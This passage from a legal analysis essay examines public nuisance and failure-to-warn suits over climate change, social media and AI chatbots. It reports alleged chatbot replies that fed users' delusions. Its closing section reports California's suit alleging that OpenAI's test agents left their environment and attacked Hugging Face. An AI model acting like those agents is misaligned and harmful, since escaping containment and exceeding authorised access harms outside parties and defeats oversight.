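This reasoning confuses the people a company must warn with the people the warning would protect. An oil company could print a notice on every gas pump without having to contact everyone whom climate change affects. If a company's duty to warn disappears when its product endangers too many people, the makers of the most dangerous products face the least liability for failing to warn. Causation would have been a stronger ground, and Booth comes close to it elsewhere in the opinion, noting that warnings to Marylanders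 alone would have been "a drop in the bucket".

Killough would have let the nuisance and negligent failure-to-warn claims proceed. Watts thought neither stated a valid claim. Chief Justice Fader joined the preemption ruling but saw no reason to decide the state-law questions. Jones Day's *Maryland Supreme Court Affirms Dismissal of State Climate Change Suits* (2026) points out that because the majority did decide them, the Maryland suits are over regardless of how the US Supreme Court rules on preemption.

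Justice Gould agreed with Booth in full but added an argument about proof that would be a problem for the cities even in a more sympathetic court. He distinguished two kinds of deception in the complaints. One is advertising, such as BP's "Beyond Petroleum" slogan and Exxon's promotion of algae fuel while it spent 0.2 percent of its capital on low-carbon energy. The other is an alleged campaign to mislead Congress and regulators so that they would not restrict emissions. To calculate damages, a jury would have to decide what laws Congress would have passed if nobody had misled it, how the world's emissions would have changed, and how that would have affected Baltimore.

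Gould is right that nobody can confidently reconstruct that history. The deception may still have had an effect, and it is uncomfortable for a rule to protect a company because it deceived so many people for so long that nobody can measure the results. But a plaintiff has to prove damages, and the opioid cases suggest that judges will not assume that marketing caused the harm.

### Whether one state's law can reach worldwide conduct

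Treating deception as the wrong leaves the cities with a dilemma. If Baltimore sues only over the deception of people in Maryland, Maryland law surely applies, but the extra fuel those people burned made almost no difference to sea level. If it sues over deception everywhere, the effect might be large enough to matter, but a Maryland jury would then be deciding what oil companies should have told drivers in Brazil.

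Companies often pay under one state's law for things they did in another. A carmaker that designs a faulty brake in Michigan may have to compensate people hurt in all fifty states. But each state's courts deal with the crashes that happened there, so the claims do not overlap. With climate change, every gallon of fuel sold anywhere contributes to the harm everywhere, so thousands of cities could each demand money over the same gallon.

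How far a climate suit under state law intrudes on other states and countries depends on what the court orders. A rule against lying about fuel intrudes little, because a company can satisfy every state by telling the truth in all of them. But a judgment for the whole cost of climate change would work much like a tax on worldwide oil sales, at a rate set by a local jury. State law therefore seems a reasonable basis for penalizing false advertising to the state's own residents, but a poor one for making a company pay for the effects of fuel burned on other continents.

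The Maryland court's majority gave foreign policy more weight than it needed to. It relied on general statements about diplomacy, some from cases about human rights abuses abroad. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Maryland Shuts Down Climate-Change Litigation* calls this "foreign policy handwaving". No specific doctrine clearly requires state law to give way because an award might affect the price of oil overseas.

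State legislatures may not be able to solve the problem either. New York passed a "climate superfund" law to make fossil fuel companies pay, but courts have ruled against it twice, according to Honolulu Civil Beat's *Will Courts Block Climate Suits By Hawaiʻi, Other States?* (2026).

### What the US Supreme Court has done in Suncor v. Boulder County

The US Supreme Court agreed on February 23, 2026 to review the Colorado decision. As of early December, it had heard the case but not decided it. The question in *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026) is whether federal law bars state-law suits over climate harm caused by emissions that cross state and national borders. The answer could decide the fate of more than two dozen similar suits, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026).

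The court also told both sides to argue whether it has jurisdiction. It can generally review a state court's decision only after a final judgment, and Boulder's suit, filed in 2018, has not gone to trial.

Eight justices heard the argument on October 5. Justice Samuel Alito had withdrawn a week earlier. The oil companies' lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, argued that the Constitution's structure alone prevents a state from regulating or allowing suits over conduct outside its borders, even if the conduct causes harm inside them. The Trump administration supported the companies. (In 2023 the federal government had urged the court not to hear an earlier appeal by the companies in the same case.)

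The constitutional argument did not go well, according to *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026). Justice Elena Kagan asked what text and precedent supported it, and Chief Justice John Roberts said people can often sue at home over conduct that affects every state. Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, also had trouble. He said the case concerned deception, not emissions, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh kept returning to a "wall of precedents" on interstate pollution, and Kagan suggested that Boulder's theory seemed to depend on excessive emissions.

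Several justices, including Clarence Thomas, also asked whether the court has jurisdiction. If it decides it does not, Boulder's suit will continue in Colorado. A 4-4 split would leave the Colorado ruling in place but would not settle the question for other states. The court is unlikely to rule until months after the argument, according to KSUT's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026).

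The EPA has recently disavowed its authority to regulate greenhouse gases, a complication that came up only briefly at the argument. The 2011 decision held that federal nuisance claims were displaced because Congress had given the agency that authority, so the EPA could not revive the claims merely by choosing not to act. But if the agency is right that it never had the authority, the reason for displacing the claims largely disappears, and the companies would find it harder to argue that a federal statute already covers the subject.

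### Dividing the cost among countless contributors

Even a city that overcomes these obstacles must persuade a court to quantify one company's responsibility. Multnomah County, Oregon, which includes most of Portland, is suing fossil fuel companies for nearly $52 billion. Suppose the whole sum is the cost of adapting to climate change, and one of the companies produced the fuel behind 2 percent of the world's emissions (an invented figure). Its proportional share would be about $1.04 billion.

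That calculation charges the company for all of its fuel, although the alleged wrong is deception. If honest advertising would have reduced its sales by a tenth, only a tenth of the $1.04 billion resulted from the deception. A court might also refuse to count emissions abroad. The United States produced about 11 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2023, according to Booth, so if the company's sales follow the same pattern, excluding foreign emissions would remove most of the remaining amount. California's lead paint judges, by contrast, made each company liable for the whole cleanup.

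| What the company must pay for | Share of the $52 billion | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| All emissions from its fuel | 2% | $1.04 billion |
| Only the emissions that deception caused | 0.2% | $104 million |
| Only the US part of those emissions | 0.022% | About $11 million |
| The county's entire cost | 100% | $52 billion |

A company's share of carbon dioxide emissions is a sensible measure of its share of the harm, because a ton warms the planet by the same amount whoever releases it. Baltimore's complaint argued that the harm cannot be divided because nobody can trace a molecule of carbon dioxide to its source, but dividing the harm by emissions does not require tracing molecules. Sherwin-Williams could not argue for dividing the harm from lead by each company's share of the lead, since much of the lead in California had never gone into house paint.

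Division by share also works better for repeated suits. If fifty counties with the same costs each won the full amount, the company would owe $2.6 trillion, against $52 billion if each collected 2 percent. But the counties would bear most of the cost themselves unless they could also recover from other producers, many of which an Oregon court could not reach.

The example leaves open whether the tons belong to the company that pumped the oil, the refinery, the airline that burned it or the passengers. Charging each of them in full would count the same ton several times. The example also leaves open when liability starts. Baltimore blames emissions since 1965, but a company could not have deceived anyone about a danger it did not yet know of. The figure of one tenth for the effect of deception, which cuts the company's bill by more than $900 million, is a guess about what millions of people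 would have done if they had heard the truth.

No American court has had to choose among these figures, because no such suit has reached a judgment after trial. *As climate lawsuits advance, the oil industry enters 'panic mode'* (Yoder, 2026) reports that none had gone before a jury as of July 2026. The courts that dismissed suits in New York and Maryland decided only that the claims would fail even if the allegations were true. In November a judge refused to dismiss Multnomah County's suit, according to OPB's *Multnomah County’s billion-dollar climate accountability lawsuit a step closer to trial* (2026). Two Native American tribes in Washington State have a trial date in February 2028, rather than the October 2029 date the companies had requested, according to Law360's *Oil Titans Denied 2029 Trial Date In Wash. Tribes' Climate Suits*.

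## Social media: nuisance claims against a digital service

Makers of paint and opioids gave up control of their products when they sold them, which helped them win in Rhode Island and Oklahoma. A social media company keeps control of its service and can change it for every user at once, so a court can order the company to remove the hazard. School districts and states have brought public nuisance claims against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and districts have also sued its competitors. The plaintiffs allege that the companies designed their apps to make teenagers use them compulsively, and that schools, clinics and police have had to deal with the results.

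### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, gives online services a defense that no paint company had. It forbids courts to treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. If a Facebook user posts a lie about a neighbor, the neighbor can sue the user but not Meta. Online services also have a stronger First Amendment defense than the California paint makers, whose defense failed because their advertisements were misleading. The First Amendment protects a company's own speech and, to a large extent, its choices about which posts to show and how to arrange them.

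A plaintiff therefore has to blame the company for something other than publishing. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the ruling against Meta discussed below, relies on two federal appeals decisions that allowed such claims. In 2021 one court let plaintiffs sue over a Snapchat speed filter and reward system that together encouraged dangerous behavior. In 2024 another court allowed claims over the death of a ten-year-old to whom TikTok's algorithm had promoted a "Blackout Challenge" video. The court held that this promotion was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not cover it.

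The TikTok reasoning has a cost for plaintiffs, because a company's own expression is what the First Amendment protects.

### What school districts could claim in Oakland

Thousands of suits over young people's use of social media are now before one federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in Oakland, California (Bansal 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). School districts filed about 1,200 of them (Agraz 2026, *Rural Kentucky School District Reaches Settlement in Social Media Addiction Lawsuit*). Breathitt County, in rural Kentucky, was due to be the first district to go to trial. It sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube for negligence and public nuisance.

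*Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the school district's theory that the companies designed their apps to be compulsive, that students' health and behavior got worse as a result, and that the district spent money dealing with the effects. The district also alleges that the companies targeted schools. In 2015 a Meta employee wrote that the product needed to work for "sneaking a look at your phone under your desk".

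Breathitt's direct costs were $62,330 for phone storage, monitoring software and educational programs, and $2,183 for damage from a TikTok challenge. Most of its claim for past losses was for staff time, which it valued at $2.2 million to $3 million over several years. Its school budget was $20 million to $25 million a year. The superintendent testified that social media problems took up about a fifth of his working time from 2017. The district also wanted money for a 15-year plan to repair the effects on its schools and students.

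The district did not have to defend its idea of a public right at this stage, because none of the companies' five arguments against its claims was that the injury was private. The best candidate for a public right is probably the community's interest in schools that can teach. That interest looks more like a shared resource than a right not to become addicted does, because a disrupted class affects every student in the room, including one who has never opened Instagram.

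Gonzalez Rogers had already ruled on the apps feature by feature. She let the districts sue over features that were independent enough of what users post, such as weak age checks, poor parental controls and obstacles to deleting an account. She barred claims over endless feeds and algorithms that promote engagement. The companies could be liable for not offering optional time limits, but not for failing to impose limits by default.

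That last distinction gives plaintiffs a claim that may be of little use. The evidence included projections that more than 99 percent of teenage Instagram users would never use Meta's optional time limit. If those projections are right, the lack of an optional limit can't have caused much of the harm.

On February 9, 2026, the judge refused to decide the case for the companies without a trial. Under Kentucky law, the district only had to show that the companies' conduct was a substantial factor in its losses, and a jury could infer this from circumstantial evidence. The district did not have to separate the harm done by features it could sue over from the harm done by protected ones. The judge was more generous to the district than the California judge in the Orange County opioid case was to the plaintiffs there. The California judge would not count harm from prescriptions that might have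 been appropriate.

The ruling on remedies was less favorable to Breathitt. The district wanted a jury to award the cost of its 15-year plan as damages, and the judge to order the companies to pay for whatever the jury left out. Gonzalez Rogers refused, because federal courts do not grant equitable remedies when damages would suffice. The district could still seek an injunction to change the apps. A government in federal court may therefore lose an abatement fund if it also seeks damages for the same work.

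The district's failure-to-warn claim also survived, and it could cover features that the design claims could not. A company that knows from its own research that a feature is harmful may have to warn people about it, even if Section 230 protects the feature itself. The judge also applied Kentucky's presumption that people heed warnings, so Breathitt could argue that it would have bought its classroom phone containers years earlier if it had been warned.

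The four companies settled in May 2026 for a combined $27 million, before a jury heard any of this, according to OpenClassActions' *Schools' $27M Social Media Settlement* (2026). That is more than the district's annual budget and about nine times its highest estimate of lost staff time, though the 15-year plan would have added to any award. The companies may have paid extra to avoid losing the first trial, so other districts cannot assume they would get as much.

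### The New Mexico jury and the $375 million penalty

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over both mental health and the sexual exploitation of children. Judge Bryan Biedscheid left a jury to decide whether Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act by misrepresenting or concealing risks, and reserved the public nuisance claim for himself.

The jury's task resembled a statewide failure-to-warn case. It had to estimate how many people under 18 had used the platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if informed. On March 24, 2026, it found 75,000 violations, a number equal to more than a third of the state's teenage Instagram users in 2024. At the maximum penalty of $5,000 each, Meta owed $375 million. The state did not have to prove how any particular teenager would have responded to a warning.

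### The factory in Santa Fe

The nuisance trial lasted three weeks in May. New Mexico wanted $3.7 billion, changes to Meta's algorithms and an independent monitor, according to *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge* (Salvatore, 2026). Meta warned that it might stop serving the state if the court imposed impractical demands (DRG News, 2026).

Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory to limit what the judge could order. They argued that a court can make a factory stop its emissions but cannot demolish it or dictate what it makes. Judge Biedscheid adopted the comparison in his August 6 decision and used it against Meta. He treated the platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its products, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution.

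The judge found interference with a public right because the harm spread beyond the apps. Children were sleeping in emergency room hallways, teachers were competing with phones, and police were sorting through abuse reports that Meta had sent without human review. These are real burdens on public institutions, but almost any common injury eventually fills hospital beds, so the same reasoning would make almost any common injury a violation of a public right. Courts in Oklahoma and Maryland refused to treat opioid addiction as a public injury despite its enormous cost to public services.

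Biedscheid's second ground is stronger. In 1940, New Mexico's supreme court held that practicing medicine without skill could be a public nuisance because it endangered the health of a whole community. Patients see an unskilled practitioner one at a time, and the practice involves no land or shared resource. The state's nuisance statute also covers anything "injurious to public health, safety, morals or welfare", if the defendant acts knowingly and without lawful authority.

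The evidence of causation was uneven. The state's expert estimated that 21 percent of New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 who had a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. He used survey data from 2023 and adjusted for the other influences the survey recorded. The estimate is still open to doubt because unhappiness may also lead teenagers to use social media more. It also covers every platform, and American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more often than Instagram. Meta's experts testified that the research does not definitively establish causation. The judge found their approach too restrictive and gave weight to educators who named Instagram as their biggest problem.

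The evidence on exploitation concerned Meta more directly, because the company's software had introduced adults to minors. Meta found in its own tests in 2019 that teenagers made up 26 percent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who try to gain children's trust in order to abuse them. In 2020 an employee attributed 80 percent of improper connections between adults and minors to a feature that suggests people to follow.

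### What the judge ordered and what he refused

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an abatement fund, about 15 percent of what the state had wanted. He allowed five years of spending instead of 15, and reduced the total because other companies had contributed to the harm. He had relied on California's lead paint ruling to hold Meta liable even though others had contributed, but he did not make Meta pay the full cost, as the California judges would have. About three-quarters of the money, $420 million, is for treatment, so the award is open to the same objection as Oklahoma's, that paying for treatment is not really abatement.

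The judge also ordered changes to Facebook and Instagram for users in New Mexico. He distinguished design from content differently than the court in Oakland did.

| Feature | Could Breathitt sue over it? | New Mexico order |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Yes | Improve them, within federal privacy law |
| Parental controls | Yes | Parents must approve changes to safety settings |
| Time limits | Only over the lack of optional limits | 90 hours a month for users under 18 |
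| Timing of notifications | No | None at night or in school hours, with exceptions |
| Recommending children's accounts to adults | No | Forbidden |
| Endless feed | No | No change |
| Algorithms that promote engagement | No | No change |

The last two rows show the weak point of the New Mexico decision. Biedscheid held that Meta's platforms were a nuisance because they maximized engagement in ways that harmed teenagers, and that Section 230 did not protect these design choices. He then refused to order changes to the feed or the algorithms, partly because such an order might violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. If ordering Meta to change a feature would treat it as a publisher, it is hard to see why holding it liable for the same feature would not. An appeals court could use that inconsistency to narrow the ruling.

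His other reason was that restricting Meta alone might damage its business and send teenagers to rival apps with the same features. He had no power over companies that were not in the case.

As part of the remedy, the judge ordered warnings for the features he left alone. Meta must show teenagers a safety banner every week, give new teenage users a daily information screen for their first 30 days, and pay for a public education campaign. He found that Meta's failure to disclose the risks clearly was itself a significant cause of the nuisance. California's dry-cleaning decision had kept failure-to-warn complaints within products liability, but the New Mexico judge treated failure to warn as part of the nuisance.

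Meta said it would appeal, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). The five-year period pauses during an appeal if the company posts a bond.

Consumer protection claims can cost a company far more than nuisance claims. In October, another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy and other matters (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). Jurors in that case had found nearly 44 million violations of the Unfair Practices Act.

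### The $17.1 billion settlement

On August 26, 2026, twenty days after the nuisance ruling, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories (News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026)). The agreement ended a newly begun trial before Gonzalez Rogers. It still needed court approval when the states announced it.

The terms, listed in the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026), go beyond the New Mexico order. Children get a combined two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, with compulsory pauses. Meta must block their access from midnight to 6 a.m. and accept an independent auditor, whereas Biedscheid had refused to appoint a monitor. The two-hour limit lasts five years. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept comparable terms, the limit becomes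 one hour on each platform for ten years, which deals with the competition problem that had stopped Biedscheid. In a settlement, a company can also agree to changes that a court might have no power to impose.

*Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm* (Eastman, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general called the deal a "weak payoff attempt".

Public nuisance law probably contributed little directly to the settlement. The states were trying claims under their consumer protection laws and a federal law on children's privacy, and Colorado's attorney general called it a consumer protection settlement. The New Mexico ruling may have increased the pressure on Meta, since it showed that a judge would order changes to the apps as well as payment. But Meta was already facing a long trial, with its chief executive due to testify.

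### From feeds to AI models

Biedscheid's order already covers Meta's AI chatbots. An expert had testified that people could draw the chatbots into sexualized conversations, and Meta expressed surprise that users were not following its instructions. The judge thought such misuse was entirely predictable. He ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized exchanges with its chatbots, and to stop adults from simulating such exchanges with a minor.

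He did not mention Section 230 or the First Amendment in that part of the decision, although an order about what a chatbot may write regulates content more directly than an order about scrolling. Section 230 may explain some of the difference. It protects a service from liability for information that others provided, but a chatbot generates its own text. A developer could answer that the user's prompt or a quoted web page supplied the harmful part. That argument is more plausible for a search summary than for a long conversation. Neither court decided this question.

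Even without Section 230, a developer could argue that a model's output is protected speech. That argument matters most when a plaintiff objects to what a model wrote, and has much less force when an AI system breaks into somebody's computer.

The judge's concern about competitors applies easily to frontier AI. Several companies develop it, and a court that restrained one could expect to hear the argument that the others would continue and take its customers.

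The evidence is harder to transfer. New Mexico had years of health surveys, school officials from across the state, and Meta's own records of harm that was already happening. Its courts can stop a nuisance before any harm occurs, but only if the harm is "highly probable". If the harm is less certain, the plaintiff may have to wait until it happens and then sue for damages.

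## Individual warning claims against OpenAI

People who believe ChatGPT has already injured them can sue its developer, OpenAI, for damages without showing that a future harm is probable, and by September 2026 dozens had done so. Many of these suits accuse the company of failing to warn, which can mean two different duties. A manufacturer may have to warn people that its product is dangerous. In a few situations, someone may also have to warn the police or a likely victim that a particular person is dangerous. In *Lines v. OpenAI*, a user relies only on the duty to warn about a product. In *Stacey v. Altman*, the family of a victim of the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, relies on both duties, although the victim was not the ChatGPT user.

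### What a warning might have done for Michael Lines

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on July 1, 2026. *Complaint*, published by Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing him, gives his account. He began using ChatGPT in 2023, once or twice a month, for meal plans, weightlifting advice and the like. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. It became his default model, and he was soon using it several times a week. That fall he told it about his bipolar disorder and his medication. On March 1, 2025, he wrote that he believed he was "the son of man", and then that he worried he was "in a crazy delusion". GPT-4o's reply described a possible divine calling and treated doubt as part of the journey. He later attempted suicide and survived.

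Lines pleads failure to warn in strict liability and negligence. He alleges that OpenAI should have warned users and their families that people can become psychologically dependent on the chatbot, that its safety features have limits, that it is especially dangerous for vulnerable users, and that nobody should substitute it for human relationships. He claims that with this warning he would have been more skeptical and used the chatbot less, and that his family and friends would have discouraged or monitored his use.

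Whether this is convincing depends on when the warning would have arrived. According to the complaint, Lines was reading clinical literature about his condition and keeping up with treatment before the crisis. He might well have taken notice if OpenAI had told him in the fall of 2024 that its chatbot could feed a manic episode. By late March he was addressing the chatbot as if it were God, and a banner about dependency would probably have made little difference. He needed the conversation to stop. Lines does allege that OpenAI could have ended it automatically, as it already did with requests that infringed copyright, but that allegation concerns the chatbot's design rather than a failure to warn.

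Warning his relatives is a separate difficulty, because a notice inside an app does not reach people who never open it. To warn families, OpenAI would have had to publicize the danger widely or ask each user to name someone it could contact.

Lines must also prove that OpenAI knew or could have known of the danger at the time, and some of his most striking evidence is too late because OpenAI published it months after he was hurt. In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that about 0.07 percent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. (The complaint gives 800,000 for psychosis or mania, which does not match its own percentage.) An OpenAI study published on March 21, 2025, a week before some of the worst exchanges,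 linked emotional use of ChatGPT to loneliness but found only a correlation.

He will therefore need internal records from 2024 and early 2025. His lawyers allege that safety staff objected to the release of GPT-4o and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cut months of testing to a week. Those objections would help him a great deal if they mentioned dependency or delusions, but much less if they were general complaints about haste.

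OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers, which helps Lines because the company could have shown every user a new warning on any day. It therefore cannot easily defend its silence in March 2025 by pointing to what it knew when it released the model. The complaint nonetheless uses the standard language of product cases, alleging that GPT-4o was defective when it "left Defendants' exclusive control". That wording suits physical goods better than a model that never left OpenAI's control.

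A new California statute, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, also bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI can still argue that Lines's illness would have led to the same crisis without the AI.

### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to warn about a person

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed two relatives at home and six people at a school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account over concerns about how she used it, but she opened a second one (Weichel 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Families filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco on April 29. They alleged that OpenAI had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" and never told the authorities (Michigan Public 2026). They also alleged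 that ChatGPT was defective because it did not challenge the shooter or direct her to real-world help. Later plaintiffs brought the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*).

The claim in *Stacey* about ChatGPT's own dangers has the same weakness as a claim by townspeople whose wells were poisoned by other people's solvent. A product warning could have saved the victims only by changing what the shooter, or someone close to her, did. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and urged her to get professional help more than 500 times. If so, a general notice about the risks of chatbots would have been unlikely to stop her when those direct recommendations had not. The figures come from the defendant, and the families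 dispute OpenAI's account of how ChatGPT behaved.

The claim about the police is much stronger on the facts, and its legal basis comes from the law on psychotherapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. No one warned her, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious threat to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may mean warning the victim or calling the police.

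OpenAI asked the court on December 7 to dismiss the suits, arguing that it has no such "special duty". People generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from one another, and the exception for therapists depends on their relationship with the patient. OpenAI did not diagnose the shooter or agree to treat her. Altman has acknowledged that many people use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach, but that does not give the company a clinician's training. Unlike most therapists, however, OpenAI had a complete written record of what she had typed.

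*Tarasoff* also involved a victim whom the psychologist could identify. In 1980 the same court refused to extend the duty to a county that had released a boy who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighborhood and then killed one. The victim's parents had argued that the county should have warned the local police, among others. The Tumbler Ridge families therefore have to persuade a judge that reporting one user who was apparently planning gun violence is more useful than raising a general alarm. That seems plausible, because police can visit a named person.

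The families also need evidence of what those police would have done. They might have found weapons, or interviewed the shooter and left. In September, OpenAI's lawyers argued that the suits belong in British Columbia because the shooting raises questions about that province's policing, mental health care and gun regulation. If they win that argument, a Canadian court would decide whether OpenAI had a duty, and that court would not be bound by *Tarasoff*.

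The police claim is strong because it identifies a specific omission. Suits filed around the start of September allege that the safety team recommended referring the account to the authorities and that officials responsible for public relations overruled it, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. British Columbia makes a similar allegation in its own suit, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. If the allegation is true, employees noticed the danger and proposed reporting it, so the claim does not depend on what a reasonable company might have noticed.

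OpenAI's count of 1,800 refusals helps show that ChatGPT did not simply assist the shooter, but it may also hurt the company here because it suggests that OpenAI's systems repeatedly detected something wrong. Much depends on what the shooter had asked for. The public may soon find out, because a judge has refused to keep all of her conversations sealed.

OpenAI's position is easier to defend when it had no such knowledge. A woman suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

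| | Who needed the warning | What they needed to know | When | How it could have prevented the injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lines*, product | Lines and his family | The chatbot can foster dependency and is riskier for people with mental illness | Before the crisis of March 2025 | Lines uses it less; relatives intervene |
| *Stacey*, product | The shooter or people close to her | The chatbot may fail to interrupt violent thinking | While she was using it | She stops using it, or someone gets her help |
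| *Stacey*, dangerous person | Police | A particular user appears to be planning gun violence | When OpenAI flagged the account | Police intervene before the attack |

A duty to report dangerous users would also burden harmless ones. If reviewers flagged one in a million of OpenAI's 800 million weekly users for violent plans (an invented rate), the company would send police about 800 names a week, and most of those people would probably never have hurt anyone. Courts could limit the duty to cases where a human reviewer judges the threat serious, but a company could then avoid liability by employing fewer reviewers. A duty based on what the company should have known would push it to monitor private conversations more closely. A narrow duty still seems better than none when a company's own staff have recommended a report.

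### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

Most of the early injury suits by users and their families are in California state courts. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), signed by Judge Stephen Murphy on February 3, granted a petition to coordinate twelve of these suits, from Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and Alameda counties. Coordination lets one judge manage the evidence and legal arguments in similar cases together without merging the plaintiffs' claims. OpenAI supported the petition, and two of the plaintiffs opposed it. The proceeding is called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431.

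California's Judicial Council then sent the cases to San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. The number later rose to 19, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. Lines sued five months after Murphy's order, so his case was not among the original twelve, and the Tumbler Ridge suits are in federal court. The complaints have a lot in common. (The one for Lines, who is alive, refers at one point to "Sam's death".)

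Murphy's order halted challenges to the complaints until a coordination judge took over. This postponed decisions on whether ChatGPT is a product and whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. The families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco on December 1, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the case of a Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son had died.

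A federal ruling also left the two questions undecided. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusions about conspiracies. Both estates sued for failure to warn, among other claims, his in federal court and hers in state court. OpenAI asked for the federal case to be dismissed or paused because the two cases overlapped. Judge Richard Seeborg refused and, according to Courthouse News, accused the company of "repeatedly misstat[ing] the law" on parallel lawsuits.

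*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about another company's chatbot, is more informative. A federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's strict liability and negligence claims over her son's death to proceed in part, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. This early-stage ruling by one trial judge does not bind California's courts.

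Whether ChatGPT is a product matters less for Lines's warning claims than for his design claims. If a court decides that it is a service, he would normally lose his strict liability claims. He could still sue for negligent failure to warn, which, like strict liability for failure to warn, depends on what OpenAI knew or should have known. Design claims differ more, because strict liability can make a company pay for a dangerous design even if the company was careful.

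### What an individual claim can and cannot reach

These suits avoid much of what made the lead paint and opioid cases difficult. The court does not have to decide whether Lines's injury violated a public right. He can produce his own conversations, and a jury can compare what OpenAI told him with what the company knew. If he wins, the damages go to him, whereas an abatement fund may pay him nothing.

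An individual can sometimes get protection in advance as well. A woman told OpenAI that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to threaten her, and sued a day after the company suspended his account. A San Francisco judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order was an emergency measure and did not establish that OpenAI had a duty to warn her. It was easy to write because everyone knew who was in danger and from whom.

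Individual claims work much less well for a hazard spread over millions of people. Even if only 1% of the 560,000 users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week came to harm, that would be 5,600 people. Each would have to prove what warning was missing and how they would have acted on it. A lonely teenager might need a different warning from a man in a manic episode, who might not believe the warning he got. OpenAI could make later warning claims harder to win by showing all 800 million users a frank notice about dependency, without changing how the model behaves.

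Lines's lawyers seem to recognize this, since they also want a court to make OpenAI end dangerous conversations automatically, build refusals that users cannot get around, and submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor. They base that request on California's Unfair Competition Law, which Lines can use because he paid for a subscription. The warning claims seek only money. Lines could also settle and drop the request, even if other users would have benefited from the changes.

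Both warning duties also require someone who could have acted on the information. If an AI model broke into a hospital's computers while its developer was testing it, the developer would have no customer to warn and no dangerous user to report. It could perhaps have warned the hospital, but only if it had known which hospital the model would attack.

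## California v. OpenAI: loss of control during testing as a public nuisance

Something close to that happened in July 2026, although the victim was a software company and not a hospital. OpenAI was testing experimental models as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court for creating a public nuisance and violating the UCL. The BBC thought it was the first suit by a US state over the attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). (Florida had sued OpenAI in June, mainly over ChatGPT, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which cites the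 attack, came from nonprofits.)

### What the state alleges

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack in which hundreds of agents worked together for about two and a half days. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that about 700 agents made roughly 17,600 hostile moves. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to break into another company's servers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

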